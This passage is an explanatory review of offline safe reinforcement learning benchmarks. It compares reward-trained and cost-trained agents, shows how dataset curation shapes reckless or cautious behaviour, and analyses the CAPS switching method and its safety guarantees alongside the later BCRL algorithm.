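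Of the 18 average episode lengths for SAC+BC in MetaDrive, 17 are whole numbers, such as 16 or 21 steps. This would be unlikely unless most of the 20 episodes behind each average had the same length. The agents may have repeated nearly the same short drive 20 times, in which case the 20 episodes provide little more information than one.

The main problem is that training the same algorithm again can produce a quite different agent, and more episodes would not solve this. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for constrained agents trained in a simulator, measures this variation by running 20 seeds on each of eight tasks and computing a 95% confidence interval for the average final score. The interval extended about 90% of the average to either side with two seeds, 40% with three, and 22% with five. With three seeds, the ranking of the methods was still unclear.

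Those figures average over eight online algorithms and over both reward and cost, so they are only a rough guide to offline agents. But if every IQL score had a margin of 40%, the cost agent's cost would still be clearly below the reward agent's on 32 of the 38 tasks, while the reward agent would be clearly ahead in raw reward on only 18. The gaps in cost are often tenfold or more, so they would remain clear despite a lot of noise that would obscure many of the gaps in reward. On CarGoal1, only the difference in cost would still be clear, and only barely.

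Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) provide better-matched evidence on spread in a later paper, *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They reran their earlier switching method, which combines an IQL reward agent with an IQL cost agent, and this time reported standard deviations over three seeds. They set low limits, which push the method towards its cost agent. With three seeds, a standard 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations to either side of the average.

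The separate cost agent had a higher cost than the reward agent on only two tasks, by 16 units on DroneRun and 19 on SwimmerVelocity. These differences could easily be chance, and new seeds might reverse them. The method's cost averaged 28.5 with a standard deviation of 15.4 on DroneRun, and 21 with a standard deviation of 30 on SwimmerVelocity. Results for the cost agents that shared a network with a reward agent also suggest chance, with a cost of 72 instead of 39 on DroneRun and 29 instead of 75 on SwimmerVelocity.

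Results on HopperVelocity are also noisy. The method's reward there averaged 0.29 with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the separate cost agent's 0.01 advantage in reward over the reward agent is negligible. The difference in cost, 145.85 against 1.20, is much less likely to be due to chance.

The results on the other velocity tasks look steadier. Reward in the rerun was 0.87 on AntVelocity, 0.86 on HalfCheetahVelocity and 0.78 on Walker2dVelocity, with standard deviations of 0.04 or less and costs below 3. The separate cost agents had earned 0.84, 0.85 and 0.78 on the same tasks. These results support the finding that an agent can avoid almost all of the cost on these tasks and keep most of the reward.

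When training stops can also affect a score. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) objects that an earlier method's developers tested the policy every 20,000 steps and reported the best result, even though offline learners aren't supposed to have a simulator for choosing when to stop. Scoring an agent after a fixed number of steps avoids this problem, but the agent may happen to perform unusually well or badly at that step.

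The IQL reward agent had the higher cost on 36 of the 38 tasks, and it also had the higher reward on 36. If it made no difference to cost whether an agent had trained on reward or on cost, which agent had the higher cost would be a coin toss on each task, and the chance of the reward agent having it on at least 36 would be about one in 370 million. The direction of the trade-off is therefore well established for IQL on this benchmark, although noise often leaves its size on a given task uncertain.

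The closest thing to a replication with another algorithm covers only one task, DroneCircle. In the 2025 paper, Chemingui and colleagues trained agents on it with TD3+BC, Fujimoto and Gu's version of TD3 with an imitation penalty. They fixed the Lagrange multiplier λ at each of five values from 0 to 5. The reward agent (λ = 0) earned a reward of 0.90 at a cost of about 91, close to the IQL reward agent's reward of 0.94 and cost of 98.

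The agent with the largest multiplier had zero cost and a reward of about 0.4, although it isn't strictly a cost agent, because its objective still counts reward. IQL's cost agent had a reward of only 0.20 at a cost of 0.23, so roughly 0.2 of the 0.74 gap between the IQL agents on this task was reward that the cost agent gave up unnecessarily.

SAC+BC's reward agent did far worse on DroneCircle, with a reward of −0.20 and episodes that lasted only 65 of the 300 steps. TD3+BC also proposes its own actions and is penalized for departing from the recorded ones, so that general approach can't explain why SAC+BC failed. The cause must be more specific, such as its settings or an unlucky training run.

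## Does the conflict come from the task or from the data?

Both the task and the data contribute to the conflict. The task limits how much reward any agent can earn at a given cost. But an offline agent learns only from recorded episodes, and researchers can make the same algorithm reckless or cautious on the same task just by changing which episodes they include. Evidence of how much the task contributes comes mainly from agents that trained by acting in the simulator.

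### One point per recorded episode

Liu and colleagues describe each DSRL dataset with a cost-reward plot. Each point is a recorded episode, with total cost on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical axis. The upper edge of the points shows the highest recorded reward at each cost. If that edge rises from left to right, some high-cost episodes earned more reward than any low-cost episode.

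The edge rises in the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, the velocity tasks and most of the MetaDrive tasks. In many of the Goal, Button and Push tasks, Liu and colleagues found no clear trend, which they attribute to the random layouts. A car in a Goal task may start with an open path to the goal, so the data contain episodes with high reward and no cost. The Bullet and velocity tasks are largely deterministic, so an episode's total reward and cost depend mostly on how the robot behaved.

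An agent can lose reward by being careful even when the edge is flat. Suppose half the layouts have a clear path to the goal and half have a hazard in the way. A fast driver always goes straight, while a careful driver goes around the hazard. In this made-up example, each cell gives the reward and then the cost.

| Driver | Clear layout | Blocked layout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 / 0 | 10 / 8 | 10 / 4 |
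| Careful | 10 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 8 / 0 |

On average, the fast driver earns 2 more points and incurs 4 more units of cost, so there is a trade-off between the two policies. The trade-off doesn't show in the plot of single episodes, where the best reward is 10 at both zero cost and a cost of 8. Neither driver can average 10 at zero cost, because a driver can't choose the layout. According to Liu and colleagues, the trade-off appears in the training curves of the agents that produced the recordings, because those curves average several episodes for each policy.

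The plot can also exaggerate the conflict. In a deterministic task, a recorded episode proves that some policy can achieve that reward at that cost. But a region of the plot may be empty only because the recorded agents were not skilled enough to reach it, so the task's true frontier can lie above the edge of the recorded points.

Lucky episodes can also mislead a learning algorithm. Liu and colleagues tested this by relabelling up to 10% of the high-cost episodes as low-cost and high-reward. Xu and colleagues' constrained algorithm then earned much less reward and incurred more cost on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

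### The same algorithm on different episodes

Behaviour cloning cleanly tests the data's influence because it uses neither the reward signal nor the cost signal. Liu and colleagues trained one clone on all of a task's episodes and another only on the episodes that met the cost limit. The table gives the average normalised reward and cost.

| Suite | All episodes | Safe episodes only |
|---|---|---|
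| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.34 / 0.75 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.52 / 0.82 |
| MetaDrive | 0.42 / 2.06 | 0.18 / 0.58 |

Selecting safe episodes cut cost by about three-quarters in every suite. It also cut reward by 26% in Safety-Gymnasium, 19% in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 57% in MetaDrive. The reward gap between the two clones was 0.12, 0.12 and 0.24 in the three suites, compared with 0.17, 0.60 and 0.41 between the IQL reward agents and cost agents. Changing the episodes, without optimising reward or cost, therefore produced a gap 20% to about 70% as large as the one between the IQL agents.

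A policy cloned from all the episodes is reckless partly because so many of the episodes are reckless. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, report that only 9% to 52% of the episodes in each dataset met their cost limits of 20 or 25. That share reflects how the benchmark's designers built the data. They thinned out similar episodes, which spread the remaining ones over the whole range of costs, and in Safety-Gymnasium the highest recorded cost is between 100 and 400, depending on the task.

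On six of the 29 tasks outside MetaDrive, the safe clone got at least as much reward as the full clone at a lower cost. On Walker2dVelocity, for example, both clones had a reward of 0.79, but the normalised cost was 3.88 for the full clone and 0.04 for the safe clone, so copying the unsafe episodes added cost but no reward. On PointCircle1, by contrast, the safe clone had a lower cost than the full clone (0.16 versus 3.98) but also a lower reward (0.41 versus 0.79).

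A clone trained only on safe data can still be unsafe. On six of the 29 tasks, the safe clone had a normalised cost above 1, and on CarCircle2 it reached 3.38. The circle tasks in Bullet-Safety-Gym have almost the same rules, but the safe clones stayed within the limit on all of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that the Bullet tasks are easier to learn because their episodes are shorter and each step covers more time. If so, part of the difficulty on CarCircle2 comes from how the simulator divides up time, not from a conflict between reward and cost.

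Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) compared more data selections in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using their own datasets from five Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks and a cost limit of 10. These are the averages for five behavior-cloned policies.

| Episodes copied | Normalised reward | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| All | 0.79 | 1.03 |
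| Near the limit | 0.79 | 1.14 |
| Near the upper edge of the plot | 0.89 | 2.24 |
| High-cost only | 0.85 | 3.29 |

The policy cloned from episodes near the upper edge earned more reward than the one cloned from high-cost episodes, and at a lower cost. Much of the cost in the high-cost episodes was therefore unnecessary. But copying episodes near the limit didn't reliably produce a cost near the limit. On DroneRun, the first policy's normalised cost was 3.57.

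The proportions of the data also matter. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) mixed recorded episodes from two agents trained in the simulator, one with a cost constraint and one without, in three proportions. The table shows the raw reward and cost of clones trained on each mixture for Car-Button. The last column is the weighted average of the two agents' own scores.

| Share from the constrained agent | Clone | Weighted average |
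|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 14.1 / 132 | 14.8 / 149 |
| 1 in 5 | 21.0 / 191 | 21.2 / 207 |
| 1 in 17 | 24.8 / 224 | 24.2 / 234 |

The clone ends up close to the average of the agents it copies. Whoever assembles the dataset largely decides how reckless it will be.

### Tempting and low-reward data

DSRL includes filters that change a dataset without changing the task. Among episodes in the lower half of the cost range, one filter removes the upper half by reward. The remaining low-cost episodes earn little reward, and high reward comes mostly with high cost. Liu and colleagues call such a dataset "tempting". A second filter does the same in the upper half of the cost range, and they call the result a "low-reward" dataset.

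In the earlier example with four routes, the first filter would delete the recordings of the detour, which earns 8 at a cost of 2. An agent would then see the fast route, which earns 10 at a cost of 8, and the slow route, which earns 3 at no cost. The detour would still be available in the task but would not appear in the data. The second filter would delete the fast route, making the detour the best route in the data.

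As expected, agents trained on data filtered to be tempting usually ended up with high reward and high cost in the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, while low-reward data tended to lower the cost. Most of the algorithms in this experiment used the cost signal, but it didn't fully protect them from a tempting dataset.

In *FAWAC*, Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024) call a dataset "tempting" when most of its episodes earn high reward but are unsafe. Their definition is based on the proportion of unsafe episodes, whereas the DSRL filter removes high-reward, low-cost episodes.

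The tempting policies described earlier earn more reward than the best policy within the cost limit. The task and the limit determine whether such policies exist, so filtering the dataset can't create or remove them. But it can delete every recording of them, and an offline agent may then never discover them.

### A measure of dataset difficulty

The paper on the Constrained Decision Transformer proposes a number for how strongly a dataset favours unsafe behaviour. For a dataset $\mathcal T$ and a limit κ, Liu and colleagues compare the best recorded episode on each side of the limit:

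$$\epsilon=\max_{\tau\in\mathcal T,\;C(\tau)\le\kappa}R(\tau)\;-\;\max_{\tau\in\mathcal T,\;C(\tau)\ge\kappa}R(\tau).$$

In an ε-reducible dataset, the highest-reward episode is safe if ε is positive and breaks the cost limit if ε is negative. When ε is positive, an algorithm that only maximises reward may well end up safe, and the constrained problem reduces to ordinary offline learning.

Suppose the recordings contain the fast route, the detour, the slow route and some clumsy drives that earn 5 at a cost of 9. At κ = 3, the best safe episode earns 8 and the best unsafe one earns 10, so ε = 8 − 10 = −2. If a researcher deletes the recordings of the fast route, the best unsafe episode earns 5 and ε rises to 8 − 5 = 3. A reward agent that can do no better than its recordings would now take the detour.

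Liu and colleagues conjecture that, within one task, a smaller ε makes the best policy harder to find. To test this, they trained three algorithms on reward alone, first on full datasets and then on reduced ones. The reduced datasets left out every unsafe episode that earned more than the episodes exactly at the limit. This raised ε, as a fraction of the highest recorded reward, from −0.040 to 0.189 on AntRun and from −0.281 to 0.102 on DroneRun. The table gives the agents' normalised costs.

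| Algorithm | AntRun, full | AntRun, reduced | DroneRun, full | DroneRun, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 2.47 | 0.91 | 4.69 | 1.03 |
| BCQ | 5.39 | 1.19 | 3.01 | 0.51 |
| BEAR | 1.69 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

Cost fell in all six comparisons, and the number of safe agents rose from one to four. The algorithms never used the cost signal, although the researchers used it to choose which episodes to delete. On AntRun, average normalised reward also fell, from 0.95 to 0.83. These reward agents were reckless largely because the full data contained unsafe episodes with high reward for them to copy. An agent that can practise in the environment could still find that behaviour, because the task is the same.

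Liu and colleagues warn against comparing ε across tasks and note that lucky starts distort it. In the example with clear and blocked layouts, ε is zero at κ = 3 because an episode on a clear layout earns 10 at no cost, but the careful driver still earns less on average.

The measure also assumes that an agent can't earn more reward than the best safe episode in its data. This assumption failed on HalfCheetahVelocity, where the SAC+BC reward agent earned far more than any recorded episode.

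### The task's own share

Agents that train in the simulator aren't restricted by a dataset, so comparing one trained under a constraint with one trained without it gives an estimate of how much reward the constraint itself takes away. Hoang and colleagues report both kinds of agent for six tasks. The table gives raw reward and then raw cost.

| Task | Cost limit | Without constraint | With constraint | Reward kept |
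|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal | 25 | 26.8 / 57.8 | 25.3 / 22.3 | 94% |
| Car-Goal | 25 | 35.2 / 61.9 | 25.7 / 21.0 | 73% |
| Point-Button | 25 | 30.0 / 129.9 | 15.6 / 24.4 | 52% |
| Car-Button | 50 | 25.5 / 245.5 | 4.1 / 51.6 | 16% |
| Cheetah velocity | 25 | 3,027 / 626.7 | 2,751 / 14.1 | 91% |
| Ant velocity | 25 | 2,972 / 624.0 | 2,830 / 18.7 | 95% |

On Point-Goal and the two velocity tasks, the constrained agent met the cost limit and gave up less than 10% of the reward, but on Car-Button it gave up 84%.

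The Point-Goal result suggests that much of the conflict in the offline results for that task comes from the data or the learning algorithm. When Haroon and Fleming cloned the safe episodes in DSRL's PointGoal1 data, the clone earned a reward of 10.4 at a cost of 12.6. Hoang and colleagues' constrained agent earned 25.3 while keeping its cost below the limit of 25. Even the offline IQL reward agent earned only 17.2, at a cost of 27. The two versions of the task may differ slightly, but the cost limit is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall in reward.

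These percentages are only a rough guide to the task's share. Hoang and colleagues used PPO for the unconstrained agents and a different algorithm, SIM, for the constrained ones, so the comparison mixes the effects of the constraint and the algorithm. The scores also vary widely. On Point-Goal, cost was 57.8 ± 38.9 without the constraint and 22.3 ± 28.0 with it. On Car-Button, the constrained agent slightly exceeded its cost limit.

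A bigger problem is that the two agents may not be the best possible. If the constrained agent is unskilled, the task's conflict looks larger than it is. On CarButton1, people controlling the car in Papadopoulos and Vouros's study earned 14.1 at zero cost, while the constrained agent here earned 4.1 at a cost of 51.6. If the two versions of the task match, safety did not require giving up at least 10 of the 21.4 points that separate the two trained agents on Car-Button. An unskilled unconstrained agent would make the conflict look too small.

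### Selecting safe episodes with a guarantee

The experiments with safe episodes rely on knowing the cost of every episode. Haroon and Fleming ask how well selection works with much less information. In their method, a labeller picks the safer clip from each pair of short clips. A network learns from these choices to score single states, and an episode's score is the average over its states. The method then trains a clone on the episodes with the highest scores.

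To decide how many episodes to keep, the method draws 200 at random, and a labeller marks only whether each one exceeded the cost limit. The method first tests the top 15% of episodes by score, which contain about 30 of the 200. It counts the unsafe episodes among those labelled and calculates how likely a count that low would be if more than a quarter of the selection were unsafe. The selection passes if that probability is at most 10%, which with 30 labelled episodes means at most four can be unsafe. The method then tries larger selections until one fails. If the first selection fails, the method issues no certificate and falls back on a cautious selection.

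The method has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection with more than 25% unsafe episodes, but more than 10% of the certificates it issues can still be false. On AntVelocity, fewer than 1% of repeated draws led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were false.

Haroon and Fleming tested the method on 15 DSRL tasks, with cost limits of 20 for the velocity tasks and 25 for the rest. The method's clones stayed within the limit on 12 tasks, compared with 2 for clones of all the data. Clones of the truly safe episodes also stayed within it on 12, but making them required a label for every episode. The certificate covered only four tasks: HalfCheetahVelocity, Walker2dVelocity, CarGoal1 and PointGoal1. The labeller in these experiments was the benchmark's own cost function, so the results don't show how well human labellers would do.

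Selecting whole episodes was important. When Haroon and Fleming cloned short safe segments instead, only 2 of the 15 tasks stayed within the limit. They illustrate the problem with a corridor where each step offers a safe action and a risky one. Suppose a fifth of the recorded trips are safe throughout, and in the rest, 70% of the actions are safe. Safe actions then make up 76% of the data. A clone copies that frequency at every step, so it gets through ten steps safely only $0.76^{10}$, or about 6%, of the time.

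Giving the safe action 20 times the weight raises its frequency to 98.4%, but the chance of 100 safe steps in a row is still only about 21%. Cloning only the trips that were safe throughout gives a policy that is always safe. This is relevant to the IQL cost agents, which also reweight single actions about as strongly. Real tasks are less extreme because the state often reflects earlier choices, and some forms of reweighting did meet the cost limit on PointGoal1.

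The clearest evidence that the data matters comes from retraining another algorithm on the certified episodes. The Constrained Decision Transformer takes a desired reward and an allowed cost as inputs and imitates recorded behaviour that fits them. Trained on the full data, it had a cost of about 37 on both CarGoal1 and PointGoal1, against a limit of 25. Lowering the allowed cost to a fifth of the limit didn't make it safe on either task. After Haroon and Fleming retrained it on certified selections for the four tasks, all 36 runs stayed within the limit.

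The result depended on the share of unsafe episodes in the selection. When Haroon and Fleming allowed up to 40% unsafe episodes, the transformer broke the limit on every navigation task with at least one selection, while plain clones stayed within it in 22 of 24 cases. They explain that a clone averages over its data, so the safe majority outweighs the unsafe minority. An algorithm that aims for high reward instead favors the unsafe episodes.

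Selecting episodes can't add behaviour that the recordings lack. On PointButton2 and PointCircle2, even policies cloned from the truly safe episodes had costs of 32.9 and 44.2, against a limit of 25, and the method issued no certificate. On SwimmerVelocity, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, but the cloned policy's cost was 58.9, nearly three times the limit of 20.

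## Can a good agent be built from the two extremes?

A reward agent and a cost agent fail in opposite ways, so a designer might use each one where the other does badly. Chemingui and colleagues trained their pairs of agents for constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS), a method that chooses between the two at every step. With IQL, CAPS keeps average cost within the limit on about nine in ten DSRL tasks, though it often earns less reward than the limit allows. The designer can change the cost limit κ without retraining, because CAPS uses it only when choosing actions.

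### One decision, step by step

In each state, both policies propose an action. CAPS adds the cost so far to the predicted future cost of each proposal and drops any proposal whose total exceeds κ. From what remains, it takes the action with the highest predicted reward:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a\in\mathcal F_t}Q^r_t(s,a),\qquad \mathcal F_t=\{a\ \text{proposed}:\ c_{\text{so far}}+Q^c_t(s,a)\le\kappa\}.$$

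If nothing remains, CAPS takes the proposal with the lowest predicted future cost, whichever agent made it.

Suppose the car in CarGoal1 has a hazard in front of it and κ is 20. The reward agent proposes driving on, with a predicted future reward of 9 and cost of 4. The cost agent proposes turning away, with a predicted future reward of 6 and cost of 1. The choice between them depends on how much cost the car has already incurred.

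| Cost so far | Total if it drives on | Total if it turns away | CAPS chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 19 | 16 | Drive on |
| 17 | 21 | 18 | Turn away |
| 20 | 24 | 21 | Turn away |

At 15, both proposals pass, and driving on has the higher expected reward. At 17, only turning away passes. At 20, neither passes, and CAPS turns away because that has the lower cost.

The two predictions make different assumptions about which agent acts after the current action. The cost prediction comes from training the cost agent, so it assumes that the cost agent takes over. That suits a safety test because, if the cost agent could still finish within the limit, the car can take one more risky step, and CAPS tests again at the next one. The reward prediction assumes that the reward agent stays in control, although CAPS may soon override it. Chemingui and colleagues describe this part of the rule as a heuristic.

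With a discount factor of 0.99, the predictions also give little weight to anything more than a few hundred steps away, while the limit κ covers up to 1,000 steps. *Beyond Hard Constraints* therefore spreads the remaining allowance evenly over the remaining steps and then discounts it, a conversion it traces to the CAPS paper. At the start of a 1,000-step episode, a limit of 20 becomes a discounted allowance of about 2. This keeps the car from using up its whole allowance on the first few hazards.

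### Why switching can beat a coin toss

Choosing between the two agents by coin toss before each episode only gives points on the line between them, but switching agents partway through an episode can give points off that line. For example, the car's trip can be split into a quiet stretch and a busy one. Each cell gives the reward, then the cost.

| Stretch | Reward agent | Cost agent |
|---|---|---|
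| Quiet | 6 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| Busy | 4 / 6 | 2 / 0 |

Over the whole trip, the reward agent earns 10 at a cost of 8 and the cost agent earns 3 at zero cost, like the fast and slow routes in the earlier example. Suppose κ is 2 and the quiet stretch comes first. Driving the quiet stretch fast has a predicted cost of 2, so CAPS lets the reward agent drive. Driving the busy stretch fast would bring the total cost to 8, so the cost agent takes over. The trip earns 8 at a cost of 2, compared with 4.75 for the coin toss.

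CAPS can also do worse than the coin toss. Suppose the busy stretch comes first and κ is 6. Driving it fast costs 6, which passes the test, and the predicted reward is 10 because the prediction assumes the reward agent will also drive the quiet stretch fast. But driving the busy stretch fast uses up the allowance, so the cost agent has to drive the quiet stretch, and the trip earns only 5. The coin toss would have averaged 8.25, and driving the busy stretch slowly and the quiet one fast would have earned 8 at a cost of 2.

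The benchmark has examples of both outcomes. On CarCircle, the IQL reward agent inside CAPS earns a normalised reward of 0.96 at a cost of 93, and the cost agent earns 0.09 at zero cost. Choosing between the two agents at random, with the odds set to reach each of the three cost limits exactly, would earn an average reward of about 0.31. CAPS averaged 0.69 without using all of the cost allowed.

On MetaDrive's EasySparse, picking one of the two separately trained IQL agents at random would earn an average reward of about 0.45, but CAPS earned 0.11 by switching between them. That is less than either agent earned alone. Excessive caution can't fully explain the low score, because always using the cost agent would have earned 0.23. Switching between the agents may put the car in positions from which neither drives well. Chance may also have contributed, since the score comes from only three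 seeds.

### What the safety theorem guarantees

Chemingui and colleagues prove a bound on the expected cost of CAPS. Let $V^c_t(s)$ be the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve from state s at step t, and let $V^{\pi,c}_t(s)$ be the expected future cost under CAPS. For an episode of T steps,

$$V^{\pi,c}_t(s)\le\max\{V^c_t(s),\ \kappa-c_{<t}\}+(T-t)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the cost so far. Apart from the last term, CAPS stays within the remaining allowance if any policy can, and otherwise incurs the lowest possible cost.

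The theorem assumes that the cost agent is optimal and that its Q-function is exact. It also assumes that when an action can lead to several next states, the lowest achievable costs from those states differ by at most ε. If each action in a state always leads to the same next state, ε is zero and the error term disappears.

The proof works backwards from the last step. An action that passes the test has an average future cost within the allowance, but the next state can be up to ε worse than average. Each remaining step therefore adds ε to the bound. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.01 adds 10, so a limit of 20 guarantees only that expected cost is at most 30. An ε of 0.1 would add 100, making the guarantee of little use.

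Chemingui and colleagues say that ε is small in most of the benchmark's tasks, but they give no measurements. This is plausible for tasks where a robot can stop without incurring cost, because the lowest achievable cost is close to zero almost everywhere. The claim is less obvious for a drone or a car in traffic.

Luck matters even though the limit applies only to average cost. Suppose the limit κ is 2, and an action leads with equal probability to a clear road or a traffic jam. The car can finish at zero cost from the clear road, but the jam adds a cost of at least 4. The lowest possible average is 2, so the action is allowed. If the car gets the clear road, however, it still has an allowance of 2, and the reward agent uses all of it. The expected cost is then the average of 2 on the clear road and 4 in the jam, which is 3 and exceeds the limit.

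*Beyond Hard Constraints* solves this problem by changing how the agent updates its budget. If the current budget is δ and action a leads from state s to state s′, the new budget is

$$\delta'=V^c(s')+\frac{\delta-Q^c(s,a)}{\gamma}.$$

Ignoring discounting, the car gets a budget of 4 in the jam and 0 on the clear road, which average 2. The researchers prove that an agent whose actions always fit this budget meets the limit on expected discounted cost, if some policy can. However, the rule may exclude some policies that would also meet the limit. In a small grid world where the researchers could compute the best policy exactly, this reduced the reward only a little, and the gap closed as the movements became less random.

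Neither theorem says how much reward the agent will earn, and both assume exact cost predictions, which no offline agent has.

### Results on the benchmark

The table shows the number of tasks, out of 38, on which each method stayed within the limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer was the safest of the existing methods that Chemingui and colleagues tested.

| Cost limit (Safety-Gymnasium / other suites) | CAPS with IQL | CAPS with SAC+BC | Constrained Decision Transformer |
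|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 5 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| 20 / 10 | 28 | 24 | 16 |
| 40 / 20 | 33 | 32 | 20 |
| 80 / 40 | 33 | 35 | 25 |
| Averaged score | 34 | 30 | 19 |

With IQL, CAPS fails the averaged test on CarCircle1, CarCircle2, SwimmerVelocity and DroneRun, the same four tasks on which the separately trained IQL cost agent fails it. *Beyond Hard Constraints* reports a rerun of CAPS that also failed on these four. CAPS relies on the cost agent to stop cost from rising, so it can't reliably limit cost when that agent is poor.

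The same problem explains much of the drop under the strictest limits. At cost limits of 10 and 5, the IQL cost agents inside CAPS would stay within the limit on only 22 tasks even if they chose every action.

A much simpler method, cloning safe episodes, does nearly as well in two of the three suites. Liu and colleagues trained policies this way, and they were safe on 31 of the 38 tasks. Their average normalised reward was only 0.02 below that of CAPS with IQL in Safety-Gymnasium and 0.05 below it in Bullet-Safety-Gym. In MetaDrive, CAPS earned twice as much reward. Much of the practical case for CAPS is that one trained pair can serve every cost limit, whereas the clones need retraining for each new one.

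CAPS can also be too cautious. On CarGoal1, its IQL reward agent has a reward of 0.41 and a cost of 19.2, which is within even the strictest usual limit. CAPS earned a reward of 0.33 there, so it must have overridden the reward agent when it didn't need to.

Adding more policies barely helped. Chemingui and colleagues trained intermediate policies on the combined value $Q^r-\lambda Q^c$, bringing the total to four or eight. With IQL, 34 tasks were safe with two policies, 35 with four and 32 with eight. With SAC+BC, the counts were 30, 32 and 33. Average reward in Safety-Gymnasium stayed between 0.34 and 0.37 throughout.

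One reason may be that switching within an episode already produces intermediate behaviour. The multipliers were also the same on every task, although the right multiplier depends on the units of reward. Some of the extra policies may therefore have been nearly identical to one of the extremes.

### Predicting each agent's own future

CAPS could instead predict what will happen if the agent that proposed an action stays in control. Chemingui and colleagues tested this with fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates the future reward or cost of a given policy from recorded steps and the policy's own next actions. When they re-estimated both reward and cost this way, average normalised reward fell from 0.57 to 0.37 in Bullet-Safety-Gym and from 0.36 to 0.28 in Safety-Gymnasium, but hardly changed in MetaDrive. When they re-estimated only the reward, the scores stayed close to the originals.

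The researchers blame estimation error, because the new cost predictions often put an action over the limit. But even exact predictions would have made CAPS more cautious, because the test now checks whether the reward agent could drive for the rest of the episode without exceeding the limit. On CarCircle, the reward agent incurs a cost of about 0.31 per step. Under a limit of 20, an exact test would reject it until about 65 of the 300 steps remained.

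Averaged over the three limits, that delay alone would lower CAPS's reward on CarCircle from 0.69 to about 0.31. The measured reward was 0.18, so estimation error may account for the rest of the drop. The original cost test avoids this problem because it assumes the cost agent takes over at the next step.

### A fallback that can still drive

CAPS resembles older designs that pair a task policy with a recovery policy. The task policy acts most of the time, and the recovery policy takes control when danger is close and gives it back once the danger has passed. The recovery policy has to take over before the system reaches an unrecoverable state, which *Beyond Hard Constraints* defines as one where no later actions can prevent a violation.

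Unlike a recovery policy, the cost agent in CAPS may need to be able to do the task. Once the car has used up its allowance, the cost agent can control it for hundreds of steps, and if it parks the car, the car reaches no more goals. Chemingui and colleagues therefore wanted a cost agent that avoids cost without giving up the task, so they had the reward and cost agents share most of a network. A shared body turns the state into features, and a separate output layer for each agent, called a head, turns those features into that agent's action.

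The table compares CAPS with separate and shared networks. Each cell gives the average normalised reward and then the average normalised cost.

| Suite | IQL, separate | IQL, shared | SAC+BC, separate | SAC+BC, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.34 / 0.77 | 0.36 / 0.75 | 0.00 / 0.38 | 0.37 / 1.02 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.56 / 0.84 | 0.57 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 1.24 | 0.55 / 0.29 |
| MetaDrive | 0.34 / 0.48 | 0.36 / 0.51 | −0.04 / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.63 |

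With SAC+BC, sharing greatly raised reward in every suite. It also raised the reward of the cost agent acting alone on 34 of the 38 tasks. But CAPS was safe on 30 tasks with sharing, down from 33 without it. With IQL, sharing made little difference.

Chemingui and colleagues attribute the gain to knowledge transfer, in which the cost agent learns features useful for earning reward and the reward agent learns features useful for avoiding cost. In their appendix, they also suggest that separate SAC+BC agents train badly and that sharing stabilises their Q-functions. The results favour the second explanation.

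The reward agent's cost should fall if the agent is learning about cost from the cost agent, but with SAC+BC it fell on only 17 of the 38 tasks. The reward agent earned more reward on 30 tasks, with its normalised reward rising from 0.05 to 0.79 on Walker2dVelocity and from −0.78 to 0.97 on AntVelocity. A reward agent shouldn't need a cost agent's help to learn to walk, so the separate training had probably gone wrong.

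IQL is a useful comparison because its Q-functions don't depend on the policy, so sharing can pass features between its two agents but can't correct their value estimates. Sharing raised IQL's average reward by only 0.01 or 0.02 per suite. Feature transfer could matter more for SAC+BC, whose separate agents had more to learn, but these experiments don't show that it did.

Sharing may work partly by making SAC+BC imitate the recordings more closely. The reward and cost heads often pull the shared body in opposite directions, while their imitation penalties both pull it towards the recorded action. This would explain why, on HalfCheetahVelocity, the shared reward agent did not run at the extreme speed of the separate one and earned a reward of 0.98 at a cost of 86, less than a tenth of the separate agent's cost.

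It would also explain the worst side effect, which occurred on CarCircle2, where most of the recorded driving is reckless. Sharing raised the cost agent's own cost there from 0 to 176, which made it useless as a fallback, and the normalised cost of CAPS rose from 0.20 to 4.98. Pairing the reward head with a head that only imitates could separate the two explanations. If the reward agent improved just as much, the improvement could not be due to knowledge of cost.

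### Teaching the reward agent about the budget

In the example with the two stretches, CAPS wastes its allowance because the reward agent was trained as if it had no limit. BCRL, the algorithm in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, corrects this in training. It first learns the lowest future cost of each recorded action. For each recorded step, it then draws a random budget large enough to cover that cost, adds the budget to the state and trains IQL on reward. The reward agent therefore learns what an action is worth to a driver with a given budget.

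If the budget is 6 and the busy stretch comes first, such an agent would value driving fast there at 5, because it would then have to drive the quiet stretch slowly. It would value driving slowly there at 8, so it would save its budget for the quiet stretch.

BCRL was safe on all 38 tasks by the averaged score, compared with 34 for CAPS in the same experiments. In Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym, it earned about as much reward as CAPS on average. In MetaDrive, it earned a reward of 0.69, compared with 0.38 for CAPS. CAPS used only about half of its cost allowance there, so BCRL's gain seems to come largely from using more of the allowance.

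The perfect safety score depends on careful tuning. BCRL uses different expectiles in each suite, and on BallRun, raising the reward expectile from 0.5 to 0.6 increased the normalised cost from 0.07 to 3.30. The score also depends on training the cost predictions for long enough. When the researchers stopped training them after a fifth of the usual steps, normalised cost rose from 0.50 to 2.79 on CarCircle1, but only from 0.39 to 0.60 on CarGoal1.

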